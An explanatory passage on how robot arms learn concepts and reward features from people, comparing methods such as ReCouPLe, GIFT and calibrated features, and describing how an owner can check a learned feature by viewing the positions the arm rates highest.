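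When a robot arm uses a concept to decide what to avoid, a version that is too broad mostly causes detours, while one that is too narrow may let the arm spill coffee on a phone. It may therefore make sense to start broad. Starting broad works less well when the robot is packing a bag, because the robot then packs the wrong things.

Contextual feature queries rely much less on what people usually want, but they need about 100 answers per feature and an existing feature to adjust. Stated reasons are a compromise, because the person indicates what should carry over. In ReCouPLe, the same reason, such as "avoids collisions", can apply to several tasks. Hwang and colleagues report that robots trained with its rewards did up to twice as well on new tasks as robots trained with the comparison methods, though a program supplied the reasons.

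A system could also use the language model to find the cases worth asking about. GIFT already produces three possible motives. If all three lead to the same answer for a phone, the system has little reason to ask the owner about it. If they lead to different answers for a paper notebook, one question would show whether the owner means electronics or anything that water can damage. Amin and colleagues suggest asking the user further questions as future work.

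### Checking a concept before relying on it

Since an agent tends to choose states where its feature is wrong, the owner should look at the states the agent rates highest. In the example with 1,000 positions, the arm's first choice is B, so the owner would see the mistake immediately. Viewing 20 random positions that the classifier accepts would give the owner only about a 23 per cent chance of seeing any of the 10 missed ones.

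Reddy and colleagues build this check into training with their imagined trajectories, which the program chooses to maximise

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

When the program searches for wrongly rewarded behaviour, J is the predicted reward. The second term measures how realistic the trajectory is. If λ is 0, the program may produce scenes that a person can't understand, and if λ is very high, it may show only ordinary behaviour and not reveal the mistakes.

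One correction may not be enough, because after the owner marks B as too close to the laptop, the arm may move to another of the missed positions. Reddy and colleagues therefore retrain the reward after each round and continue until the user is satisfied.

This check covers only the scenes the owner looks at. Before relying on the concept more widely, the owner could move the laptop, replace it with a phone and then empty the cup, looking at the arm's preferred positions after each change. Changing one thing at a time makes the cause of a failure easier to find.

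Some methods let the owner inspect the concept directly. In the calibrated-feature study, participants saw thousands of hand positions coloured by the feature's value, and could move a slider to change the stove's heat or the utensil. On average, they ranked a version higher when it had learned from more of their answers, so the display was informative. The researchers note that such displays work less well for features that depend on rotation. GIFT produces a list of matches, which could show an owner that the phone counts as a laptop and the notebook as a distractor, but would not reveal a fault in the laptop feature itself.

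Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could show the person examples of what it has learned so far during teaching, to help them choose the next examples. An owner who has taught several features also needs to check how the arm behaves when it uses them together, because small errors can add up. This apparently happened when novices taught FERL every feature.
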